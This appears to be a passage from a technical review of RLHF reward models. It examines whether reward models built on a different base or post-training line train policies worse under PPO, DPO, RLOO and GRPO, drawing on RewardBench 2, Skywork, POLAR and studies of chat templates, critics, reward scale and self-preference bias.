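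The largest improvement on the Llama policy came from a mismatched reward model, POLAR-7B, which Dou and colleagues built on InternLM2.5. They first trained it to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model. It raised the Llama policy's average by 9.0 points, the InternLM3 policy's by 6.7, and each of the two Qwen policies' by 6.0.

POLAR differs from an ordinary reward model in two ways that may make a mismatch less harmful. It scores each response against a reference answer from a stronger model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. Its training text also included output from three of the four policies, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and both Qwen models. The result shows that a reward model can train a policy from another family well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint.

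### Human votes after DPO

Frick and colleagues included the same two Skywork reward models in an experiment that used human votes to test which benchmark measurements predict how people will rate a trained policy. They built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, which Malik and colleagues later used, along with others, to check their own results.

Researchers sampled 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts and scored them with nine reward models. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response became the chosen response in a preference pair. The rejected response came from a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for all nine reward models. The researchers then trained nine copies of the Llama model with DPO, one on each set of pairs, and put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better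 one. Over six days in September 2024, they collected 12,190 votes and used them to calculate a rating for each model.

The nine trained policies were rated between 1172 and 1216, and the untrained policy was rated 1178. The policy trained with the matched Skywork reward model was rated 1176, and the one trained with the Gemma-based reward model was rated 1173. The 95% confidence intervals extend about ten points on either side, so these two policies can't be distinguished, and neither was measurably better than the untrained one. On the usual rating scale, a 3-point lead means winning about 50.4% of comparisons.

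The experiment can't separate the effect of the base model from that of reward model quality across all nine reward models, because most of them also differ in size, preference data and developer. Reward models from the same family can also give very different results. The 7B InternLM2 reward model led to a rating of 1204, the third highest, while the 20B one trained on the same preference data led to 1173. This 31-point difference is about ten times the difference between the two Skywork reward models.

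Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between scores on their benchmark and the Arena ratings. The best single predictor of the ratings was how often a reward model agreed with human votes on individual pairs of responses. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings among these reward models. Benchmark scores had therefore failed to identify the most useful reward models before RewardBench 2, though this experiment was not designed to study starting checkpoints.

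DPO may also be unable to show the effect that Malik and colleagues found. In this experiment, the reward models only selected responses that the untrained policy had written, so training did not use the sizes of the scores, and no reward model had to score responses from the policy after it had changed. This setup is closer to best-of-n sampling than to PPO, and the mismatched reward models in RewardBench 2 performed best at best-of-16. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may place different demands on a reward model.

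### Same data, Llama and Qwen bases

A second series of Skywork reward models allows a better test. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models built on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. All but one experimental version trained on the same 26 million preference pairs. Shang and colleagues used six of these reward models, including one built on Llama 3.2 1B and one on Qwen3 1.7B. Two of their policies, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Qwen3 1.7B Base, come from the same two pretrained models, so each of these two reward models shares a base with one policy and belongs to a different family from the other policy.

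Shang and colleagues trained every policy for two passes over 9,808 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The policy generated four responses to each prompt. They used the score from ArmoRM, another reward model, as a stand-in for the true quality of a response. The table shows how much the average ArmoRM score rose in training with four of the six Skywork reward models. Each figure is the mean of three runs, with a standard deviation between 0.001 and 0.014.

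| Policy | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.362 | 0.389 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.286 | 0.272 | 0.238 | 0.281 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | 0.234 | 0.241 | 0.213 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 2.213 | 2.203 | 2.179 | 2.214 |

The smaller Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models improved the 1B Llama policy by the same amount. The Llama-based one improved the Qwen policy by 0.010 more than the Qwen-based one did, a negligible difference next to the total gain of 2.2. The mismatched reward model therefore produced the full improvement in both cases, whereas the mismatched reward models in RewardBench 2 produced about a quarter of it.

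The Qwen-based 8B reward model did better than the Llama-based 8B one on all four policies, including both Llama policies, even though its RewardBench 2 score is lower (78.4 against 84.1). We would expect this result if the Qwen-based model were generally better for training, whatever the policy's family.

Shang and colleagues also had a GPT model compare responses from before and after training, using one run for each combination of policy and reward model. The trained 1B Llama policy won 74.1% of comparisons with the smaller Llama-based reward model and 70.4% with the smaller Qwen-based one. For the Qwen policy, the corresponding win rates were 96.1% and 94.6%. With 500 prompts, each of the Llama policy's win rates has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so these results don't show a benefit from matching base models either.

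The experiment differs from RewardBench 2 in several ways that could have hidden an effect:

- The policies are much smaller, and the measure of success is a judge's opinion of chat responses instead of benchmarks of mathematics, coding and knowledge.
- Shang and colleagues rescaled the rewards in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes differences in how widely the reward models spread their scores.
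- The Skywork reward models trained on nearly a hundred times as many pairs as the Tulu mix contains. That much training may erase more of what a reward model takes over from its starting checkpoint.
- *Skywork-Reward-V2* names the model series but not whether each reward model started from a base or an instruction-tuned version. The shared pretrained base is certain, but a shared post-training line is not.

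The last difference matters because the reward models that failed in RewardBench 2 also shared the policy's pretrained base. So neither experiment shows a benefit from sharing a base. None of the other experiments repeats RewardBench 2's comparison of two post-training lines.

### The same reward model with different policies

One of the 13 reward models that Shang and colleagues used apparently comes from the RewardBench 2 project. Judging by its name and its benchmark score of 72.8, it is the best one that Malik and colleagues built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so it is either the reward model from run 13 or a closely related one. In run 13, the Tulu policy gained only 0.4 points.

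With ArmoRM as the judge, this reward model was among the weaker ones for every policy. It tied for tenth on the 3B Llama policy and ranked twelfth on the 1B Llama policy, last on OLMo 2 and eleventh on Qwen3. This fits the suspicion that reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are less useful for training, whatever the policy. Its rankings with the GPT judge were less consistent, at seventh, eleventh, twelfth and second.

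But even with a low-ranked reward model, the four policies gained between 89% and 97% as much as they did with the median reward model. Either something specific to the Tulu experiment made this kind of reward model nearly useless there, or this kind of reward model improves chat responses in ways that the nine evaluations in RewardBench 2 barely measure.

Another reward model gave far more erratic results. It is built on the 1.8B version of InternLM2, so it comes from a different family than all four policies:

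| Policy | Change in ArmoRM score | Win rate against the untrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | +0.281 | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | +0.220 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | −0.969 | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −1.945 | 0.9% |

By ArmoRM's scores, this reward model was the best of the 13 for OLMo 2, and the only one that made the Qwen policy and the smaller Llama policy worse. The two Llama policies are from the same family and differ mainly in size, yet the larger one improved and the smaller one collapsed. How well a reward model works depends on the policy, as earlier experiments by Razin and colleagues also indicated, but model family alone can't predict these four results.

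On the OLMo 2 policy, reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to produce worse training results, even though none of them had a matched starting checkpoint or came from the same model family as the policy. Across the 11 of 13 reward models with a RewardBench 2 score, the rank correlation between that score and the ArmoRM gain is −0.86, and it is −0.87 when the GPT judge's win rates replace the ArmoRM gain. The correlation with the ArmoRM gain is weaker on the 3B and 1B Llama policies (−0.41 and −0.36) and positive on Qwen3 (+0.33).

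Malik and colleagues attributed the poor results of their highest-scoring reward models to the mismatch. In the OLMo 2 runs, the same pattern appeared even though the reward models did not differ in whether they matched the policy, so some of the loss in RewardBench 2 could come from another property of high-scoring reward models. Eleven reward models and one small policy, tested on a single kind of prompt, are too few to settle this.

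RewardBench 2 cites an earlier study by Ivison and colleagues (2024), which found that reward models with different benchmark accuracy performed similarly well in PPO. RewardBench 2 found the same for its nine matched reward models with Tulu data. This weak link between accuracy and training results doesn't show whether the starting checkpoint matters.

### What is known about GRPO

Shang and colleagues say in a footnote that they also tried GRPO and saw similar results, but they give no figures. The footnote refers to their experiments as a whole, which were about predicting training results from accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about mismatched starting checkpoints.

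RLOO is closely related to GRPO. For the four responses in the earlier GRPO example, which scored 1, 2, 3 and 6, RLOO gives adjusted values of −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4, which are proportional to GRPO's. Unlike RLOO, GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so a prompt whose scores barely differ gets as much weight as one whose scores differ widely. The RLOO results make it plausible that a Qwen-based reward model could train a Llama policy well under GRPO, but they can't show how this rescaling would affect a mismatched reward model.

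A June 2026 study by Song and colleagues used GRPO and involved models from several families. The policy, Qwen3.5 9B, learned to talk with a simulated dementia patient. During training, a much larger Qwen model scored each complete conversation against written criteria and checked it for safety. This judge wrote its assessments as text, so it was not a reward model that outputs a single number. The researchers used the same judge to compare PPO, GRPO and two GRPO variants. They then had Claude Opus 4.7 grade the trained policies, so that a shared Qwen style would not inflate the results, and added a check with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the grader.

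If Claude and DeepSeek rank the finished policies in the same order, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the choice of grader. That agreement wouldn't show that a DeepSeek judge would have trained an equally good policy, because both graders scored conversations only after the Qwen judge had determined which behaviour the training rewarded. To compare judges from different families as sources of reward, the researchers would have had to train one copy of the policy with each judge and grade the copies the same way.

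The claim that mismatched reward models train policies poorly under GRPO is therefore an extrapolation from PPO. A direct test would need only two new runs, each training Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO, one using the reward model from run 4 of RewardBench 2 and the other using the one from run 15. Under PPO, the policies trained with these two reward models finished 3.1 points apart. A similar gap under GRPO would also show that PPO's critic isn't needed to produce the effect.

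## Could tokenizers, chat templates or training settings explain the gap?

Tokenizers cannot explain the gap in RewardBench 2, because all 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used in PPO split text the same way as the policy. But a reward model with the policy's tokenizer can still have been trained on a different chat template. PPO programs often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, so a mismatch in the reward model can carry over to the critic. Two reward models' scores can also differ in scale.

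A difference in tokenizer, chat template or training settings could worsen a reward model's results in PPO without affecting them in best-of-16, where the Llama-based reward models came first. Best-of-n has no critic and uses only the order of the scores. The evaluation code may also format text differently from the training code. If one of these differences caused the gap, a developer could correct it and keep the higher-scoring reward model.

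### Scoring a policy that has a different tokenizer

A policy outputs token ids, whole numbers that stand for entries in its vocabulary. Another model's vocabulary assigns the same numbers to other pieces of text. The detour through plain text therefore takes several steps:

1. The program decodes the policy's ids into text.
2. It removes the markers of the policy's chat template, which leaves the plain prompt and response.
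3. It wraps both in the reward model's own template.
4. It encodes the result with the reward model's tokenizer.
5. It runs the reward model on the new ids and reads the score at the final token.

The score is a single number for the whole response, so the program doesn't have to translate anything back into the policy's tokens. PPO and GRPO need the same conversion.

Suppose the policy answers the prompt "Name a colour of the rainbow" with "Red", and that in its vocabulary "Red" has the id 250 and the marker that ends the assistant's turn has the id 900. In the reward model's vocabulary, 250 stands for "tax" and 900 stands for "ing".

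| What the program passes on | What the reward model reads |
|---|---|
| The policy's ids, unchanged | A garbled question and the answer "taxing" |
| Decoded text that still contains the policy's markers | The question and "Red", among fragments of unfamiliar markers |
| Decoded text in the reward model's own template | The question and "Red", in the format it learned from |

The program can still run if the ids are passed on unchanged. Both ids exist in the reward model's vocabulary, so the reward model returns a score for "taxing" and the policy trains on that score. An error appears only if an id is outside the reward model's vocabulary.

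Leftover markers are harder to notice, because the question and answer are still readable. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* shows the template for Qwen2, an earlier Qwen model. The template puts a special marker and the speaker's role before each message and another marker after it. If a conversation has no system message, the template adds one that calls the model a helpful assistant. If a Qwen2-based reward model received text in Llama's format, the text would lack that message, and the tokenizer would break Llama's markers into ordinary characters. The last token, where the program reads the score, might then be a piece of punctuation.

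### What common training libraries do

Malik and colleagues trained their reward models and policies with Open Instruct, a library from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). According to Ai2's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, a page of the library's documentation, the program stops with an error if the policy and the reward model have vocabularies of different sizes. The check is meant to ensure that the reward model can score every token the policy produces, which implies that the program passes the policy's token ids to the reward model unchanged. Because the check compares only sizes, it would not detect two different vocabularies of the same size, or different chat templates used with the same vocabulary.

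The open-source library verl can do the full conversion from the policy's tokenizer and template to the reward model's. According to verl's *Config Explanation*, the user sets the reward model's "input tokenizer" to the policy's tokenizer. The library then decodes the policy's output to plain text, applies the reward model's template and scores the result. Setting this option to null skips the conversion, which is correct only if the two templates are identical. If they differ, the user also has to turn on a separate option, off by default, that keeps a copy of each prompt without the policy's template.

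The sample command in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the PPO documentation for the TRL library, takes separate paths for the policy and the reward model. Both paths lead to EleutherAI models, so the command doesn't show how to combine model families. The default example in OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* gets its rewards from a separate Python file. A developer who calls a reward model from such a file can handle the decoding and formatting there, but is also responsible for getting them right.

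Conversion errors could make a reward model from another family look useless when only the formatting is wrong. They must be avoidable, though, since Dou et al. and Shang et al. improved policies with reward models from other families.

### The chat template in RewardBench 2

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu 3 models use different chat templates. The Llama-based reward models could have learned from preference data in Meta's format or in Tulu's. Malik and colleagues list the data, learning rates and numbers of epochs for these reward models, but do not appear to say which template they used.

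If these reward models were trained on preferences in Meta's chat template, PPO probably gave them text in a format they hadn't seen in that training, because the policy's token ids include the Tulu template's markers. The benchmark and best-of-16 code could still have used Meta's format, so the reward models would have worked normally there. This mistake would produce high benchmark scores, good best-of-16 selection and poor PPO training. The explanation fails if Malik and colleagues used the Tulu template for all their reward models.

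Template differences matter most at the end of the response. In their PPO experiments, Lambert and colleagues read the reward model's output only at the end-of-sequence token. If the policy's template ends a response with a different marker from the reward model's template, the score comes from a position that the reward model was not trained to score.

How much damage an unfamiliar format does depends on how strongly a reward model relies on exact tokens. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model that differ in this respect. An explicit reward model has the added output layer that turns an internal vector into a score. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score comes from the probabilities of a language model, for example one that a developer has trained with DPO:

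$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_θ is the model after preference training and π_ref is the model before it. A response scores highly if preference training made it more probable.

Razin and colleagues built both explicit and implicit reward models from six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, using the same preference data and loss. The implicit reward models were less accurate than the explicit ones when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. An explicit reward model's score depends on a response mainly through the internal vector, which can be similar for two wordings of the same answer. With an implicit reward model, raising the score of one wording can leave the score of another unchanged or lower it.

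Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle that asks for a closed route through every point of a graph. The implicit reward models scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit ones, but couldn't generate any valid routes.

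The reward models in RewardBench 2's PPO runs are all explicit, so the difference between explicit and implicit reward models can't explain the gap. Two of them were built on Tulu 3 RL, a checkpoint that had already been through DPO, but they are explicit because they received a new output layer like the others. Razin and colleagues' result does suggest that an explicit reward model should tolerate some change in surface form, but they changed the wording of responses, not the chat template markers around them.

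Malik and colleagues released a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Running the benchmark on it once with Meta's chat template and once with Tulu's would take only minutes and show how much accuracy depends on the format. If accuracy dropped sharply with Tulu's template, a formatting mistake would be a serious possibility, though only the original training code could confirm it.

A mistake of this kind is easier to make within one model family than between families. When a Qwen-based reward model scores a Llama policy, the program has to convert the policy's tokens to plain text, and the developer has to think about how to format it. When the tokenizers match, the program can pass the token ids straight to the reward model without causing an error message. This could help explain why the gap appeared between two relatives of Llama 3.1 and not in the experiments that mixed families,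 but nobody has tested it.

### Whether the critic came from the reward model

A critic, like a reward model, is a language model that outputs a single number, so developers often start it as a copy of the reward model. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) recommends the same start because it can improve the first policy updates and reduce drift.

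Lambert and colleagues also started the critic as a copy of a reward model for Tulu 3. They compared this with starting it from a DPO checkpoint, in runs that rewarded correct answers to school mathematics problems. Starting from the reward model led to the highest test score on those problems and a higher average across all evaluations.

Ai2's list of implementation details for Open Instruct leaves out the critic's starting point, and Malik and colleagues don't appear to give it either. But their work comes from the same institute as the Tulu 3 report and shares several authors with it, so they may well have kept the practice of initializing the critic from the reward model. If so, each Llama-based reward model was paired with a Llama-based critic, and we can't separate the effects of the two in the PPO runs.

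A poor critic can do a lot of harm because PPO relies on it for most tokens. The advantage of a token is the value that determines whether PPO makes it more or less probable. Leaving out the KL penalty, the usual formula amounts to:

$$A_t = \lambda^{T-t} R \;-\; V_t \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \lambda^{\,k-t-1}\, V_k$$

*R* is the reward model's score for the finished response, *T* is the position of the last token, and *V_t* is the critic's estimate just before the policy writes token *t*. Lambert and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so for a token 100 places before the end, the score has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. That token's advantage depends almost entirely on how the critic's estimates change over the next few dozen tokens. The score therefore affects the early part of a long response mainly through the critic, which must first learn from it.

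*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes a policy that had learned to write long chains of reasoning, but whose responses collapsed in length under PPO because the critic was badly fitted. The paper reports that pretraining the critic to fit the starting policy prevented the collapse, and that a good fit matters more when the starting policy is stronger.

Other evidence suggests that PPO can recover from a poorly initialized critic. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports similar results whether the critic started from the reward model or from the SFT model with a random output layer. OpenAI used 6-billion-parameter critics for InstructGPT policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, so a critic doesn't have to start from the same checkpoint as the policy. Even a matched critic starts with poor estimates, because an ordinary reward model has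 only learned to score complete responses.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that a critic copied from an ordinary reward model takes 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. For PPO with a reward model, Lambert and colleagues planned 300,000 responses in batches of 224, or about 1,340 steps. If the runs in RewardBench 2 were similarly long and a mismatched critic adapted at the same rate, it would have been inaccurate for only about 2% of training. The 2026 paper also tried pausing the policy's training for 25 steps while the critic learned, and the policy ended up worse than without the pause. A short delay in the critic's learning therefore seems unlikely to reduce a policy's improvement by three-quarters. But none of these experiments used a critic from another post-training line, which might adapt more slowly.

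The experiments that mixed model families couldn't have shown harm from a mismatched critic, even if it caused the whole gap in RewardBench 2. A critic has to estimate a value at each of the policy's tokens, so a developer can't simply copy it from a reward model with another tokenizer. When Dou and colleagues trained a Llama policy with a Gemma-based reward model, their critic almost certainly started from something else. The RLOO runs by Shang and colleagues had no critic. Repeating run 15 with its Llama-based reward model and a critic copied from run 4's Tulu-based reward model would separate the critic's effect from the reward model's under PPO. GRPO avoids the problem because it doesn't use a critic.

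### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Malik and colleagues note that reward models can have widely different score ranges. They therefore compared ranks instead of raw scores when they tested whether reward models favour text from their own starting model. PPO uses the raw scores and subtracts a KL penalty with a fixed weight β.

The best possible policy under this objective shows how the two interact. For one prompt, the objective is the expected value of *r* − β log(π/π_ref), which can be rewritten as:

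$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z(x)* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π\*. The scores enter π\* only as *r*/β, so doubling every score has the same effect on π\* as halving β. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change π\*, because *Z(x)* cancels it.

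If the starting policy is equally likely to produce two responses and their scores differ by 0.1 points, then at β = 0.05 the best policy is about 7 times (e²) as likely to produce the higher-scoring one. If another reward model ranks them the same way but scores them 0.2 apart, the factor is about 55 (e⁴). With a gap of 1 point, it would be nearly 500 million. A real PPO run stops long before reaching such a policy, so reward scale matters mostly through its effect on individual updates.

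Normalizing advantages in PPO removes part of the effect of score scale. Lambert and colleagues subtracted the mean from each batch of advantages and divided by the standard deviation. If the scores double, the penalized reward changes from *r* − β*k* to 2*r* − β*k*, or 2(*r* − ½β*k*), where *k* is the log-ratio in the KL penalty. Once the critic has adjusted, the division removes the factor of 2, leaving an update with half the penalty. A reward model with a small score range therefore makes the KL penalty relatively strong, which can keep the policy close to its starting point.

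The check with a lower β tests only a small difference in score scale. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 has the same effect as multiplying all scores by 1.54. The gap remained, so scores that were too small by about that factor can't be the whole cause. But if the Llama-based scores varied a quarter as much as the Tulu-based ones, an equal comparison would need a β of 0.0125. Lambert and colleagues searched a wider range, from 0.05 down to 0.01, in their own experiments with a reward model.

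The Llama-based scores could also have been too large. The Bradley-Terry loss ties the size of a score difference to the reward model's confidence, so a more accurate reward model will often score good and bad responses further apart. A fair comparison would then need a higher β, but the check used a lower one. However, a policy trained with too weak a penalty usually improves and then gets worse, and Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run. A gain of only 0.4 points at the best checkpoint doesn't fit that pattern well.

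Changing β can shift results enough to matter here. In an early Tulu 3 experiment with reward models trained on UltraFeedback, the policy averaged 55.7 before PPO, 55.5 after PPO with β = 0.05 and 54.5 with β = 0.0325. These are single runs with a higher learning rate than in RewardBench 2, so some of the one-point difference between the two PPO runs may be noise. They also show that PPO in this line of work could fail to improve a policy under ordinary settings.

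Open Instruct also gives a fixed penalty of −10 to any response that doesn't end properly, whichever reward model is in use. This penalty is severe if the other scores lie between −2 and 2, and mild if they range over 40 points. If −10 replaces the score instead of being added to it, then shifting all of a reward model's scores by a constant also matters. With a reward model whose typical score is −12, for example, unfinished responses would score higher than typical finished ones.

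GRPO removes differences in scale more completely. Doubling the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6 from the earlier example gives 2, 4, 6 and 12, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 3.74. The adjusted values are still −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Because the KL penalty is usually a separate term, doubling the scores leaves the whole update unchanged and is no longer equivalent to halving β. If scale alone caused the gap in RewardBench 2, the gap should disappear under GRPO.

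Another test would keep PPO and divide each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over a sample of the starting policy's responses. This would put the rewards in run 4 and run 15 on the same overall scale. It wouldn't help with prompts where a reward model gives all the policy's responses nearly the same score, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the differences on those prompts small compared with the differences on other prompts.

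## Do reward models prefer text that resembles their own base model's output?

Reward models slightly prefer text that resembles their own base model's output, but nobody has shown that this preference harms training. A reward model keeps almost all the weights of its starting checkpoint, so it may give higher scores to text that the checkpoint would be likely to generate. If so, the Llama-based reward models in RewardBench 2 could have trained the Tulu policy poorly because they rewarded it for writing like Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as well as for giving better answers.

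A reward model's preference for text that resembles its own base model's output can explain the gap only if it changes how the reward model ranks responses from the same policy, since those are the only responses it scores during PPO. Following the preference must also keep the policy's evaluation scores lower than they would otherwise be. Most of the evidence is about text from different models, or about single words.

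### Scoring responses from eight models

Malik and colleagues tested their reward models for self-preference. They took 977 chat prompts, collected responses from eight language models, and scored every response with each reward model. For each prompt, they ranked the eight responses by each reward model's scores, then averaged each language model's ranks across prompts.

The eight models differ in quality, so a high rank for Qwen's responses doesn't by itself show a bias. Malik and colleagues therefore compared how different reward models ranked the same responses. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's responses higher than Llama-based and Qwen-based ones did, and the other two groups likewise favoured responses from their own starting models. Malik and colleagues describe this preference as slight but statistically significant.

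The preference data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on the Tulu mix ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on Skywork data did, probably because the Tulu mix contains responses from a Tulu model. But reward models still tended to favour their starting model when Malik and colleagues separated them by training data.

This test includes the two base models behind the PPO gap, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3. If reward models built on them differ after training on the same data, the difference must come from the base models' post-training.

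This preference could come from similar style, but a reward model may also fail to penalize the mistakes its base model tends to make. For example, if Qwen models often make a particular algebra error, a Qwen-based reward model may overlook it where a Llama-based one would not. The 977 prompts had no verified answers, so the test can't distinguish between these two causes.

Researchers have studied self-preference much more in LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade text, than in reward models, and the results are mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges and found that eight favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it and three did neither. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for response quality and found that GPT and Claude judges favoured text from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Beyond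 the Surface* (2025), two reasoning models with different post-training but the same base, Qwen 2.5 32B, both overrated their own responses relative to the reference judgments.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference for a model's own text. It also describes a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that judges give higher scores to text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually easy for it to predict, so this tendency can look like self-preference.

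### One-word answers

Responses from different models differ in length, format and accuracy. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided these differences in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by using single-token responses. They gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma.

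Two of the reward models came from the same developer and used the same preference data, but one was built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "love" highest and slurs and words for violence lowest. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

Christian and colleagues then measured how similarly each pair of reward models ranked the tokens. When considered alone, whether the two had the same base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in similarity. When the analysis also included how close the two were on the original RewardBench leaderboard, that closeness had a coefficient of 0.69 and sharing a base model had a coefficient of only 0.05.

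The base model could still matter substantially despite its small coefficient, because base model and leaderboard rank are correlated in this sample. Three of the four Gemma-based reward models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th on the leaderboard, and all six Llama-based ones ranked between 10th and 20th. Reward models with similar ranks therefore usually had the same base, and ten models are too few to separate the two effects well.

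Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten reward models with 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked in various wordings for the best thing in the world, and half asked for the worst. The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to classify words. Its agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and its communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

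When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) were between 0.40 and 0.43. For normally distributed values, an effect of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

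For both the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models, the ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction when the prompt asked for the worst thing. A reward model that ranks authority words relatively high in both cases may give those words higher scores regardless of the question.

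The 2025 study found a similar effect with word frequency. Most of the ten reward models scored common words higher than rare ones, even as answers to a question asking for the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues suggest that some of what a language model learns in pretraining about which words are likely still affects its scores when it becomes a reward model. The preference for common words resembles the finding that LLM judges favour text that is easy for them to predict.

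### Where the difference between Gemma and Llama begins

To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues tested the language models behind the reward models. They asked Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B the same 54 questions and recorded the log probability of each of 82 nouns as the answer. The instruction-tuned Llama ranked agency words higher, while the instruction-tuned Gemma ranked communion words higher. As before, the pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing. The pretrained versions showed the same pattern, so the difference existed before either developer began post-training.

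They also compared the models without choosing the words in advance, by treating the log ratio of Llama's and Gemma's probabilities as an implicit reward. The plain log ratio is misleading here, because it can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the token's average probability:

$$s(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p(y) + q(y)\big)\big(\log q(y) - \log p(y)\big)$$

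Here *p* is the token's probability under Gemma and *q* its probability under Llama. A junk token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a log ratio of 13.8 but a weighted score of only about 0.000007. A word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 has a log ratio of 0.69 and a weighted score of 0.21.

To check the method, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The weighted score identified all ten as the words that had changed most. When they compared the original Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting symbol.

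"Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. With one exception, the gap widened as the models got larger.

### How much preference data removes

The ten public reward models differ in data and training method as well as base model. To control for this, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, using the same preference data and settings for both. They used either about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback.

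In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models became small with about 100,000 pairs.

Christian and colleagues also trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. These leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. The gap did not narrow during the Skywork run and remained after training on 106,000 pairs. Preference data can therefore reduce an inherited difference between one pair of base models but leave a similar difference between another pair intact.

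Two public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers trained them with an extra loss term that preserves the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases. The controlled runs may also have kept more of the starting model than usual, because they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

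The Llama-based reward models in RewardBench 2 were trained on at least 271,000 pairs, over two and a half times as many as the largest controlled run. In the test with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues still found a lean after training on the same Tulu mix. The Skywork-V2 reward models that Shang and colleagues used were trained on 26 million pairs, about 245 times as many as the largest controlled run. If the gap between Llama and Qwen closes with enough data, that could help explain why Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models worked equally well in Shang and colleagues' experiments.

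### Would this preference make a policy worse?

The inherited values can't explain the PPO gap in RewardBench 2, because they come from pretraining, which the Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models shared. If pretraining differences made reward models worse for training policies, mixing model families should have caused harm, but the closest comparisons in Dou et al. and Shang et al. showed little or none.

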